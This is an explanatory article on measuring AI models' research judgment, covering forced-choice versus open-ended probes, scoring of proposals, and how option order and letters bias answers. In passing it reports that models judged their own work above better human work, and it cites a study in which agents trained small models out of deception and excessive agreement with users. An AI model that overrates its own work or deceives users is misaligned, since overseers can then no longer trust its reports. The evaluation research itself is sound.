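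For the biomedical question, a decoy might let experts approve the agents' decisions but not revise or redirect them, without saving the experts any time. This option is plainly worse than full expert oversight but harder to compare with the citation tools. Adding it could make expert oversight look better without giving any new reason to choose it.

A decoy effect is easy to test for. If a model's preferences are consistent, a new option can take picks away from expert oversight but can't add any. If expert oversight's share rises by more than noise would explain, that suggests a decoy effect. Questions with two options avoid the problem, which is a good reason to use them. An evaluator who needs a third option, perhaps to include the model's own proposal, should also run the original pair.

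### Options that only hindsight can supply

In a Taste-Bench detour, the better option may be one that nobody would have thought of before the first direction failed. Pan and colleagues therefore tell their generator to reject a question unless a competent engineer, seeing only the record up to the decision point, could have proposed the better option. For example, "Raise the timeout the error reports" fails this test if the error hasn't happened by the decision point.

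When an agent discovers a deciding fact during the run, the generator should first try moving the decision point to just after the discovery. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an agent discovers that the tools for the programming language Go are missing. A question set before this discovery would be unfair because the tested model couldn't see the problem. If the question is set just after it, it can ask whether to search the machine for another copy of Go or build the software in a container that already has the right version.

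A released question about the automation software Ansible seems to meet the rule. The agent must add a placeholder to some documentation without breaking compatibility, and the better option leaves the default output of two helper functions unchanged. In the recorded run, the agent took the other option and changed the output, and three existing tests failed. A careful engineer could have proposed the better option before that change, because the task required compatibility and the agent had already listed the relevant test files.

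GPT-5.6 Sol knows the outcome when it applies this rule, so it can make mistakes, some of which later filters catch. One rejected question came from a task to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. At the decision point, a combination of attacks had succeeded 80% of the time and a one-pixel attack 43%. The answer key still listed the one-pixel attack as the better choice, because the combination later ran out of time on the full set of images. The task hadn't mentioned a time limit, and the judge models didn't confirm the label.

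Even a released question may depend on information that came later. Pan and colleagues had a model sort the questions by how far into the run one must look before the better option is clearly justified. The 14 tested models averaged 62.3% accuracy when a decisive fact was already in the record, but 21.0% when the justification required substantial later work. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest barely helped, changing the overall scores of two models by −0.2 and +2.2 points.

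Open-ended proposals provide a separate check on hindsight. If several strong models make many proposals at a decision point and none resembles the better option, the evaluator should suspect that this option was available only in hindsight. The option could also be unusually original, so someone who hasn't seen the outcome should review the question before the evaluator discards it.

### How to ask openly first

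The following procedure measures what a model would propose before the evaluator's options can influence it:

1. Give the model the record up to the decision point and ask what the project should do next. If the options concern only one part of the project, such as how to repair the embedding table, name that part. Otherwise the model may answer about something else.
2. Ask for one concrete action, about as long and detailed as the supplied options.
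3. Repeat the question in new conversations, perhaps ten times, with the settings the agent would normally use. The share of proposals that take a certain direction estimates how often the model would start with it, while the whole set shows what the model can think of.
4. Remove duplicates, show the model its own proposals in another new conversation, and ask it to pick one.
5. Have someone who doesn't know the answer key mark whether each proposal matches option A, option B or neither.
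6. Compare the unmatched proposals with the better supplied option, to see whether any are as good or better.
7. Offer the supplied options, again in a new conversation.

The separate conversations matter because a model that can see its earlier proposal may pick the option most similar to it to be consistent, and a model that has already seen the options may repeat one when asked for its own idea.

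Asking models for their own proposals needn't take many more answers than a forced-choice test. Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs come from 19 papers, so an open version needs only one prompt for each paper. Ten proposals per prompt would take 190 answers, compared with the 160 each model gave in the original test. An evaluator could also match each proposal against everything the paper's authors recommended, not just the direction used in one pair.

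For each question, the open and closed answers can be combined as follows:

| | Picks the better option when shown it | Picks the other option |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposes the better option unaided** | Can probably reach this direction alone | Has the idea but undervalues it |
| **Doesn't propose it** | Recognizes it only with help | Misses this direction, but may have another good one |

#### A worked example

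Suppose an agent picks the better option 80% of the time when shown it, but includes it among its own proposals on only 35% of questions. If it chooses equally well from its own list, it picks that option unaided on 0.35 × 0.80 = 28% of questions. Reporting only the 80% would greatly overstate how often the agent would pick that option when working alone.

The 28% depends on several assumptions, including that the model chooses as well from its own list as from the evaluator's pair. It may not, because its own list may be longer or contain stronger competitors. The procedure therefore has the model pick from its own proposals, so the evaluator can measure the rate directly.

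The calculation also treats proposing an option and preferring it as unrelated, but a model may be more likely to propose the options it likes. If the model would choose the better option on every question where it proposes that option, the answer is 35%. If the questions where it would choose the better option overlap as little as possible with those where it proposes it, the answer is 15%, since 80% and 35% add up to 15 points more than 100%.

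The number of proposals also affects the result. If the 35% came from five independent proposals, and every question was equally hard, each proposal would have about an 8% chance of containing the option. Twenty proposals would then include it on 82% of questions. The real increase would probably be smaller, because on some questions a model will never think of the option. An evaluator should therefore report how many proposals the model made.

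The model reaches this particular option on 28% of questions, but other good options may exist. If it lists a different, equally good option on 40% of the remaining 65% of questions, and picks that option 80% of the time, that adds 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.80, or about 21 percentage points. The model would then reach a good option on about 49% of questions.

### Scoring the proposals

#### Matching to a reference

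The easiest way to grade a proposal is to check whether it means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that recent language models do this about as reliably as people when given the correct answer. Models that judged answers without a reference were less reliable, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

But these results apply only to questions with a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their exam questions, which had several possible answers or made sense only with the options. Research decisions usually have several reasonable answers, so although a match shows that the model found the reference direction, a proposal that doesn't match can still be good. A vague proposal such as "improve the embeddings" could match almost any repair, so the instructions for matching should require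 a specific action.

ResearchTrails, released in October 2026, applies matching to research decisions. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) extracted 13,271 decisions from the code histories of 599 machine-learning papers. A model receives the first one, two or three decisions in a project and describes the next one in its own words. A judge model then compares this with what the researchers did and scores it from 0 to 4, with up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and up to 2 for taking the same kind of action.

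Gong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 134 projects, with and without help from other projects. The most successful help was a set of "skills", which are written guidelines that Opus 5 derived from the decision histories of 19 projects. These are the average scores, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge:

| Help given to the model | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.256 | 1.289 | 1.445 |
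| Histories of two similar projects | 1.361 | 1.460 | 1.498 |
| Skills derived from finished papers only | 1.500 | 1.231 | 1.271 |
| Skills derived from decision histories | 1.697 | 1.557 | 1.607 |

The skills from decision histories raised the score by 0.29 on average, and they also ranked first when Opus 5 was the judge. To check the judges, Gong and colleagues wrote decisions that were related to the real ones but different, which were meant to score 2. GPT-5.6 Sol gave them an average of 2.39. So even with the skills, the model's proposals were on average less similar to the researchers' decisions than these test decisions were.

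A higher similarity score doesn't necessarily mean a better proposal. The score ignores specific choices, so a proposal to set the batch size (how many examples a model processes at once) to 128 gets full marks if the researchers set it to 32. The researchers also later abandoned 11.5% of their decisions and replaced another 12.1%, so a model gets full marks for proposing a direction they were about to abandon, but may lose points for proposing its replacement.

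The skills encourage predictable proposals by instructing the model not to predict "a new unrelated object" and, when in doubt, to expect an extension or replacement of the latest decision. This is sensible advice for guessing what researchers will do next, but it may discourage better ideas that the researchers didn't have. Gong and colleagues say that how to judge the effectiveness of an arbitrary decision is still an open question, so they use similarity as a substitute.

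#### Blind comparison

In a blind comparison, an expert decides whether the project should pursue the model's proposal or the better supplied option, without knowing which is which. Unlike matching, this can give credit for a good idea that nobody had listed. The same writer should rephrase both, because style can influence the verdict. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, and their stated reasons included greater length and more elegant writing.

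Even experts who ignore style may be wrong about which direction would work. Pan and colleagues cite research showing that judgments of ideas often reverse once someone carries the ideas out. A blind comparison therefore shows only which proposal experts prefer, and several experts should judge each pair.

#### Execution

The most direct way to test proposals is to run them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) to compare ideas from people and AI. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and excessive agreement with users, in small language models. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviors. They implemented each human idea, trained the model with three different random seeds, and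 scored the results on the same benchmarks as the agents' methods.

This was practical because each method needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip and the benchmarks could measure the results. Many research directions take much longer to test and have no agreed measure of success. A comparison should also use the same implementer for all proposals, as Sherburn's *TasteVal* does.

A reasonable compromise is to match all the proposals, send the unmatched ones to blind comparison, and run a random sample of those the evaluator has the resources to run. If the evaluator runs only the most promising proposals, the results will provide little information about the rest.

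### Whether choosing is easier than proposing

Recognizing a good option is probably easier than thinking of one, because a list narrows the search. Chandak and colleagues found evidence for this when they gave models questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, with and without the options. They used only questions that had one correct answer and made sense without a list. Scores fell by more than 20% across models when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. Some models lost more than others, which changed their ranking, so the best model at choosing options may not be the best at proposing them.

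Earlier work suggested that models might be better at producing answers than at judging them. *The Generative AI Paradox* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten sets, at least one model was better than people at writing an acceptable answer but worse at choosing the correct one from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven. On a summarization task, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy to rule out, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

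*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, also from 2023, found that models sometimes contradicted themselves between giving an answer and checking one. Training the models to be consistent partly fixed this and improved their ability to produce answers, check them, or both, without any labeled data. Both papers studied models that are now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence about current ones.

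The results on exams and language tasks are compatible. The paradox paper compared models with people, so it doesn't imply that a model's choices are worse than the answers it writes itself. The tasks also differed in how many answers were acceptable. An exam question like those Chandak and colleagues used has one right answer, which is hard to produce but may be easy to recognize. A conversation can continue in many acceptable ways, so writing a continuation may be easier than telling the intended one from one that is subtly wrong.

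A research project may have several good next steps, but a carefully made forced-choice probe offers two plausible ones and accepts only one. A model could do badly on such a probe and still propose sensible directions of its own, or do well by picking directions it would not have thought of itself.

Recent results at first seem to favor the view that models are better at producing ideas than at judging them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviors on which researchers had submitted ideas. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the best model on TASTE matched researchers' choices between safety proposals only slightly more often than chance.

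But the agents could test each method on the benchmarks, so they didn't have to rely on their own judgment to find the best one. They needed an average of 6.4 hours of testing to pass the best human idea, so their early proposals were usually not enough. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' result was the best of roughly 150, which makes it look better than it was, and that the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The study shows that models can find good methods by proposing and testing many of them, but not that their first proposal at a decision point would be good.

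In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Performance was similar. In the Taste-Bench experiment, by contrast, the notes had more than doubled the number of tasks solved. One likely reason for the difference is that the notes described directions that had already worked on the same tasks, while the human ideas were untested. The research agents could also try many methods and abandon the human idea if it did poorly. Supplied alternatives probably matter most when a model gets one attempt and no feedback, as in a probe.

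Tests on longer assignments show weaknesses in both producing and judging work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, including planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a tested model judge its own proposals against the supplied options.

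These comparisons differ in whether the model faced the same question both ways:

- **Same questions, but not research decisions:** Chandak and colleagues removed the options from exam questions, and the paradox paper used open and closed versions of the same language tasks.
- **Research, but only proposing:** ResearchTrails, the Epoch tasks and the study by Chen and colleagues have no version in which the model chooses between supplied directions.
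- **Research, but only choosing:** Trehan and Chopra leave a comparison with open-ended proposals to future work, and TASTE asks models only to judge proposals.

Taste-Bench comes closest to a direct comparison. Agents running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 produced its engineering runs, and in every detour the agent took the worse direction first. When GPT-5.5 later took the benchmark and saw both directions, it averaged 59.5% on the engineering and research questions. This doesn't show that seeing the options helped, because Pan and colleagues selected the detours where the agent had gone wrong, and another attempt from the same point might have started with the better direction.

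Such variation is common. In 111 of the 124 parallel engineering questions, the two directions came from separate attempts by the same model. An evaluator could restart a model many times from each decision point, without showing it any options, and count how often it takes the better direction. Comparing that rate with how often it picks the better direction on the same questions when shown the options would measure how much the options help.

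## How option order and letters change a model's answer

Even when two research directions are equally plausible and neutrally worded, a model may pick one because of its place in the list or the letter in front of it.

### From a list of options to a letter

The evaluator joins the research situation, the question and the options into one text that ends where the answer should begin. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. When the prompt ends in "Answer:", most of the probability usually falls on the option letters. The software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

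The model answers with a letter, and the research directions affect that answer only by making one letter more probable than another. If "A" is a likely continuation for reasons unrelated to the question, option A has an advantage whatever research direction it contains.

Many early experiments measured the probability of each option letter at the first token of the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) pointed out that these probabilities might be more sensitive to option order than the answer a model writes. It compared the two and found that models trained to follow instructions were more robust than the earlier tests had suggested.

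Research probes generally use the written answer. When a model reasons first, as in Trehan and Chopra's test, the reasoning becomes part of the text from which it predicts the letter. If the model ends its reasoning by recommending expert oversight, it is almost certain to give the letter for that option. Option order can then affect the answer mainly through the reasoning, for example by changing which option the model examines first.

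### Separating the letter from the place

In an ordinary list, A always comes first. A model that keeps picking A may therefore favor the letter or the place, and swapping the two options can't show which. To find out, an evaluator has to move the letters separately, which gives four versions of the biomedical question:

| Version | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Citation tools | B. Expert oversight |
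| 2 | A. Expert oversight | B. Citation tools |
| 3 | B. Citation tools | A. Expert oversight |
| 4 | B. Expert oversight | A. Citation tools |

A model that always picks the option labeled A chooses expert oversight in versions 2 and 3, while one that always picks the option listed first chooses it in versions 2 and 4.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, ran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 and other early models. They used questions from a US census survey, such as whether a person has health insurance, and collected 3,000 responses for each model and question. On most questions, the models favored both the letter A and the option listed first. The preference for A tended to be stronger, especially in small models.

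One possible reason small models favor the letter A is that "A" often begins an English sentence. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the letter B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and the small models then favored I instead. They also tried letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N. This made label bias somewhat less frequent but substantially increased position bias. Using equally common letters therefore doesn't guarantee unbiased answers, because a model may rely more on an option's position when its letter doesn't influence the choice.

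In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of order and letters in another way. They reversed the letters while leaving the options in place, and reversed the options with their letters attached. They also tried the usual reordering, in which the options move and the letters stay in place. For three commercial models of the time (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5), moving the options changed more answers than changing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On a science test, for example, Gemini Pro changed 5.7% of its answers when only the letters moved and 15.7% when the options moved with their letters. The open Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

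Another experiment, by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), seems to contradict this. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, they tested 20 models and concluded that label bias was the main cause, while position bias varied irregularly between models and tests. They measured how much accuracy varied with the letter that marked the right answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the exam-style test, this spread was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option.

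Both groups tested versions of GPT-3.5, but Zheng and colleagues measured a consistent lean toward certain letters, while Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer. Many answers can change without any overall lean if half the changes favor an earlier option and half a later one. Removing the letters also changes the task, because the model then has to write out a whole option.

These models are now old, and current models may differ in whether an option's letter or its position affects their answers more. Swapping two options in the usual way changes both the letter and the position of each, so an unstable choice can come from either bias or from chance.

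### The letter prior

Zheng and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. For each letter,

observed probability ∝ prior for the letter × preference for the option behind it.

The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. The prior is the model's tendency to produce a letter regardless of the option's content. The formula assumes that the preference, which reflects the option's content, stays the same in every order. Since A normally comes first, the prior for A also includes any bias toward the first position.

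Suppose a model's prior is 60% for A and 40% for B, and it slightly prefers the citation tools, by 55% to 45%. The two orders then give the following results:

| Order | Product for A | Product for B | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation tools are A | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 | A, the citation tools, with 65% |
| Expert oversight is A | 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 | A, expert oversight, with 55% |

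The model picks A in both orders, so its choice of research direction changes when the options swap places. If it preferred the citation tools by 70% to 30%, it would pick them in both orders. In the second order, the products would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for expert oversight and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the citation tools. With a 60% prior on A, the choice flips whenever the model's preference for the option it prefers is below 60%.

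We can also calculate the prior from the two orders. The ratio of A to B is 0.33/0.18, or 1.83, in the first order and 0.27/0.22, or 1.23, in the second. The model's preference raises the first ratio and lowers the second by the same factor, so multiplying the ratios cancels it out. The product is 2.25, and its square root is 1.5, which corresponds to a prior of 60% for A and 40% for B.

Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior in a similar way from a small sample of questions, such as 5% of a test. The method needs access to the letter probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. It is also less informative for a model that reasons before answering, because the letter probabilities mostly reflect a decision the model has already written down.

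### Why close calls flip

According to the formula, the same small prior should change close decisions but not clear ones. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, had already suggested that flips come from uncertainty between the leading options combined with a preference for certain positions. In one of their examples, the question is what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale, and the options include "overpriced" and "expensive". Both GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT changed their answers when the options were reordered.

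For questions where reordering the options changed a model's answer, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. The models said yes more than 94% of the time. This would be stronger evidence alongside the same figure for questions where the answer didn't change. When the researchers kept only the two options that a model ranked highest, GPT-4's accuracy on a common-sense test hardly changed (84.3% to 84.2%). Reducing a list to two options may therefore not remove the difficult part of the decision.

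Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 41 open models and 12 tests. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once in every position, and recorded whether the model's choice of content changed. One question asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. The small model Phi-3-mini answered A in all four orders, so it was right only when heat was A. In the other three orders, heat still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A received the rest. The content of the options seemed to influence the model's answer, but not enough to outweigh its bias toward the first option.

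Ok and colleagues tested whether flips generally happen on close calls, using the gap in probability between the two leading options in the original order. They reported the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen question that flipped has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen question that didn't. A value of 0.5 would mean that the gap is useless for predicting flips, and 1 would mean that every flipped question has a smaller gap than every stable one. The median AUC across their combinations of model and test was 0.85.

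The gap comes from one of the answers that determine whether a question flipped, so part of its link to flips could be circular. Ok and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis and looked for changes only among the other answers. On tests with at least three options, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.82. To check whether small gaps and flips were both simply signs of a wrong answer, they also looked only at questions that a model got wrong in every order. The AUC was still 0.76, so the closeness of the options matters in addition to accuracy. However, these results don't prove that uncertainty inside the model causes the flips.

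More accurate models changed their answers on fewer questions when the options were reordered, with a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of questions where the answer changed. But a model may still choose the same wrong option in every order.

The letter prior helps explain which letters a model's changing answers favor, but it is a weaker explanation of why they change. In the experiments by Ok and colleagues, answers to the flipping questions leaned toward the letters that a model's estimated prior favored. When they removed the prior on tests with at least three options, 3.5% of all questions stopped flipping but 2.7% started, which suggests that a single fixed prior isn't the whole cause. The prior may differ from question to question, or order may also affect how a model weighs the options themselves. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a model without an overall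 preference for A gives stable answers.

### The size of the effect when there is a known answer

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that moving the right answer to a different position could greatly change a model's score. The open model Llama-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU when the right answer was always A, but 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 60.9% when the answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

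The effect is usually smaller in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They put the right answer at A for every MMLU question, then at B, C and D, and recorded the difference between the best and worst scores. The table shows these differences in percentage points for six of the models. The last column gives the largest difference among the Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish versions, with step-by-step reasoning.

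| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Largest in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce position bias, but the evidence for reasoning is more consistent. When models answered directly, the smallest was the most biased, but Qwen3-235B was more biased than Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V4 more than DeepSeek-V3.2. With step-by-step reasoning, five of the six models had differences between 1.5 and 3.6 points.

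The language of the test can matter more than the size of the model. GPT-5.2's difference was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, so an evaluator can't rely on English results when running a probe in another language. Adding solved example questions can also create a bias. With five examples and direct answers, the difference for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

Li and colleagues also describe "thinking" models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias. But they tested this only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4 showed so little bias without thinking that thinking could barely reduce it. The claim is therefore well supported for DeepSeek-V3.2 on exam questions, but much less certain for research decisions.

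Some newer models answer exam questions so consistently that any effect of option order is hard to detect. Ok and colleagues gave three commercial models 535 MMLU questions with the options in different orders and asked for one letter. They also repeated the original order to see how often the answers changed by chance.

| Model | Answers that changed on a plain repeat | Answers that changed with a new order |
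|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated unchanged. Without the unchanged repeat, ordinary randomness in the other two models' answers would have looked like an effect of order.

### Order effects in research choices

The largest order effects in a research probe come from Trehan and Chopra's pilot, which had 35 questions with three options each. They put the authors' option at A, B and C in turn and tested three models. Each score is the share of questions on which the model picked the authors' option:

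| Model | Authors' option at A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7% | 60.0% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 Max | 25.7% | 51.4% | 68.6% |

Qwen3 Max seemed either worse than guessing (33%) or as good as Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the position of the authors' option. It was running in thinking mode, so reasoning at length didn't prevent this here.

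Other models in the pilot also leaned toward C. Trehan and Chopra collected 105 answers from each of nine models in the original order, where C was the authors' option for only 18 of them. GPT-5.2 Pro picked C 62 times and Qwen3 Max 65 times. Seven of the nine picked C more than a third of the time. But on exam questions, Li and colleagues found that models generally did best when the right answer came first. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's bias on an exam and use the result to correct a research probe.

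Trehan and Chopra switched to two options, partly because of these results. In the final test of 80 pairs, the share of unstable choices ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 21.5%) to 28.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (20.0% to 39.5%). The intervals are wide because the samples are small. A model choosing at random would be unstable on half the pairs.

#### Results from Taste-Bench

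Taste-Bench has many more questions and covers newer models. In Pan and colleagues' results, a model's average accuracy exceeds its both-order accuracy by half the share of questions it got right in only one order. The accuracy columns weight engineering and research equally, while the last column covers all 502 questions.

| Model | Average over the two orders | Right in both orders | Questions right in only one order |
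|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.2% | 59.7% | 54 (11%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 50 (10%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.2% | 54.0% | 86 (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 51.6% | 89 (18%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54.9% | 43.3% | 114 (23%) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 51.8% | 37.7% | 137 (27%) |

Mistral Medium 3.5's score drops 14.1 points when it must answer correctly in both option orders, compared with 5.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Mistral's apparent changes of answer may come from its 24 responses with no readable answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only two such responses, so unreadable answers can't explain its result.

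The counts show that models' answers were unstable when the option order was reversed, but not whether models preferred the first or the second option. This is because Pan and colleagues separate the answers only by initial and reversed order, and the initial order was shuffled for each question.

TASTE averages scores over the two orders, which stops a simple preference for one position from raising or lowering the score but also hides whether a model's choices change with the order. A model that always picks the proposal shown first scores exactly 50%, so a score near chance could come from this habit or from stable preferences that match the researchers' only half the time.

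### Why research choices might flip more

An obvious explanation is that research options are often close in merit and a model can't check which is right. In an exam, it can sometimes settle the question by recalling a fact or doing a calculation. In the biomedical project, more reasoning can produce good arguments for both the citation tools and expert oversight. If the model ends up with only a slight preference, a small bias can decide the answer.

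#### Older models

The difference between exams and research choices could reflect differences between the models tested, but GPT-5.6 Terra has results on both kinds of question. On MMLU, it changed 6.7% of its answers when Ok and colleagues reordered the options. On Taste-Bench, it was right in only one order on 17% of the questions. It changed its answer more often on Taste-Bench even though it had fewer ways to do so, since those questions have two options and MMLU questions have four.

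The model's age can't explain this gap, but the tests differ in other ways. Taste-Bench puts a long record of an agent's work before the options, and most of its questions concern software engineering. The long record might make answers less stable even when one option is clearly better.

Better models seem to change their answers less often. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which lead Taste-Bench, changed theirs on about 10% of questions, and the weaker models in the table did so more often. Even 10% is far higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.6% on MMLU.

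#### Small samples

Small samples are a serious problem for the three-option pilot. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the authors' option on 15 of the 35 questions when it was at A and on 25 when it was at C. Trehan and Chopra don't report how many answers changed in each direction. At most, Opus could have gained 20 matches and lost 10 with the move from A to C. In that case, if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time, so the result for Opus could be partly luck.

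The evidence is stronger for Qwen3 Max, whose matches rose from 9 to 24. At most, it gained 24 matches and lost 9, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. This model's preference for later options is probably real, although its size is uncertain. On Taste-Bench, even the steadiest models in the table changed at least 50 of 502 answers, so small samples don't explain the instability there.

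#### Randomness between runs

Randomness is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because neither Trehan and Chopra's two-option test nor Taste-Bench repeated the questions in the same order. Trehan and Chopra's pilot gives a rough estimate of how often answers change at random. They asked each pilot question three times, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answer all three times on 74.3% of them. If one answer differed from the other two on the remaining 25.7%, two answers to the same question, chosen at random, would disagree about 17% of the time. The middle column below shows the same calculation for the other models.

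| Model | Estimated change on a plain repeat, three-option pilot | Change when the order was swapped, two-option test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 17% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 13.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 18.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 10% | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 28.7% |

The estimate averages 16% for a plain repeat and 19% for a swap. The comparison is imperfect because the pilot used different questions and a third option lets answers vary more. Still, randomness could explain much of the instability in the two-option test. Qwen3 Max, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the most likely exceptions, since their answers changed far more often after a swap than the estimated rate for a repeat.

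Randomness doesn't explain the three-option results for Qwen3 Max nearly as well. It would make answers vary, but it wouldn't consistently shift them toward C. A consistent shift toward one position is therefore much better evidence of an order effect than the number of answers that changed.

#### Evidence that the options are close

Unstable choices were concentrated on some of Trehan and Chopra's questions. Across all pairs of the eight models, there were 107 cases in which both models were unstable on the same question. We would expect about 79 if each model's unstable choices had fallen on random questions. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so some questions seem to make models unstable in general.

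We would expect this if some pairs of options are closer than others. But it doesn't separate order effects from randomness, because a close call is also easier to change by chance. Close options can make a model sensitive both to the order and to small random differences between runs.

People's answers also suggest that the pairs vary, and that not every research choice is a near tie. Of the 20 pairs that received at least three definite answers in the human pilot, people disagreed on 12 and were unanimous on eight. Coin flips would have produced only about two unanimous pairs. Trehan and Chopra have released all the model responses, so anyone could easily check whether models were less stable on the pairs that divided people, although 20 pairs would give only a rough answer.

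The evidence fits the idea that close options make research choices less stable, but nobody has tested this directly on research questions. With an open model, an evaluator could repeat Ok and colleagues' analysis to see whether choices flip where the two letter probabilities are close. With a commercial model whose probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator could ask each question many times in both orders. If the explanation is right, the choices that change with the order should mostly be on questions where the model's answers also vary when the order stays the same.

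## Choosing which orders and labels to run

An evaluator can't stop a model from favoring the letter A or the last place in a list, but they can choose the orders so that every option benefits from such a preference equally often. Researchers call this counterbalancing. The main designs need the following number of prompts per question:

| Design | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | What it balances |
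|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 1 | 1 | Places, but only on average over many questions |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | 2 | Everything for a pair; only early against late places in a longer list |
| Rotation | 2 | 3 | 4 | Places |
| Williams design | 2 | 6 | 4 | Places and neighbors |
| Rotation plus reversals | 2 | 6 | 8 | Places, but with four options not all neighbors |
| All orders | 2 | 6 | 24 | Everything |

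### From one order to all of them

With a single order, an evaluator can't tell whether a model's choice depends on the option or its position. *PageRecall* (2026) reports that its system for answering questions from research papers picked D on 22 of 50 questions. D was always the last option, so the test couldn't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position.

Running a pair in both orders solves this problem. *BayesJudge* (2026) demonstrates it for models that compare two answers, using essentially the same calculation that gave the letter prior earlier. The second prompt is well worth running, because in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

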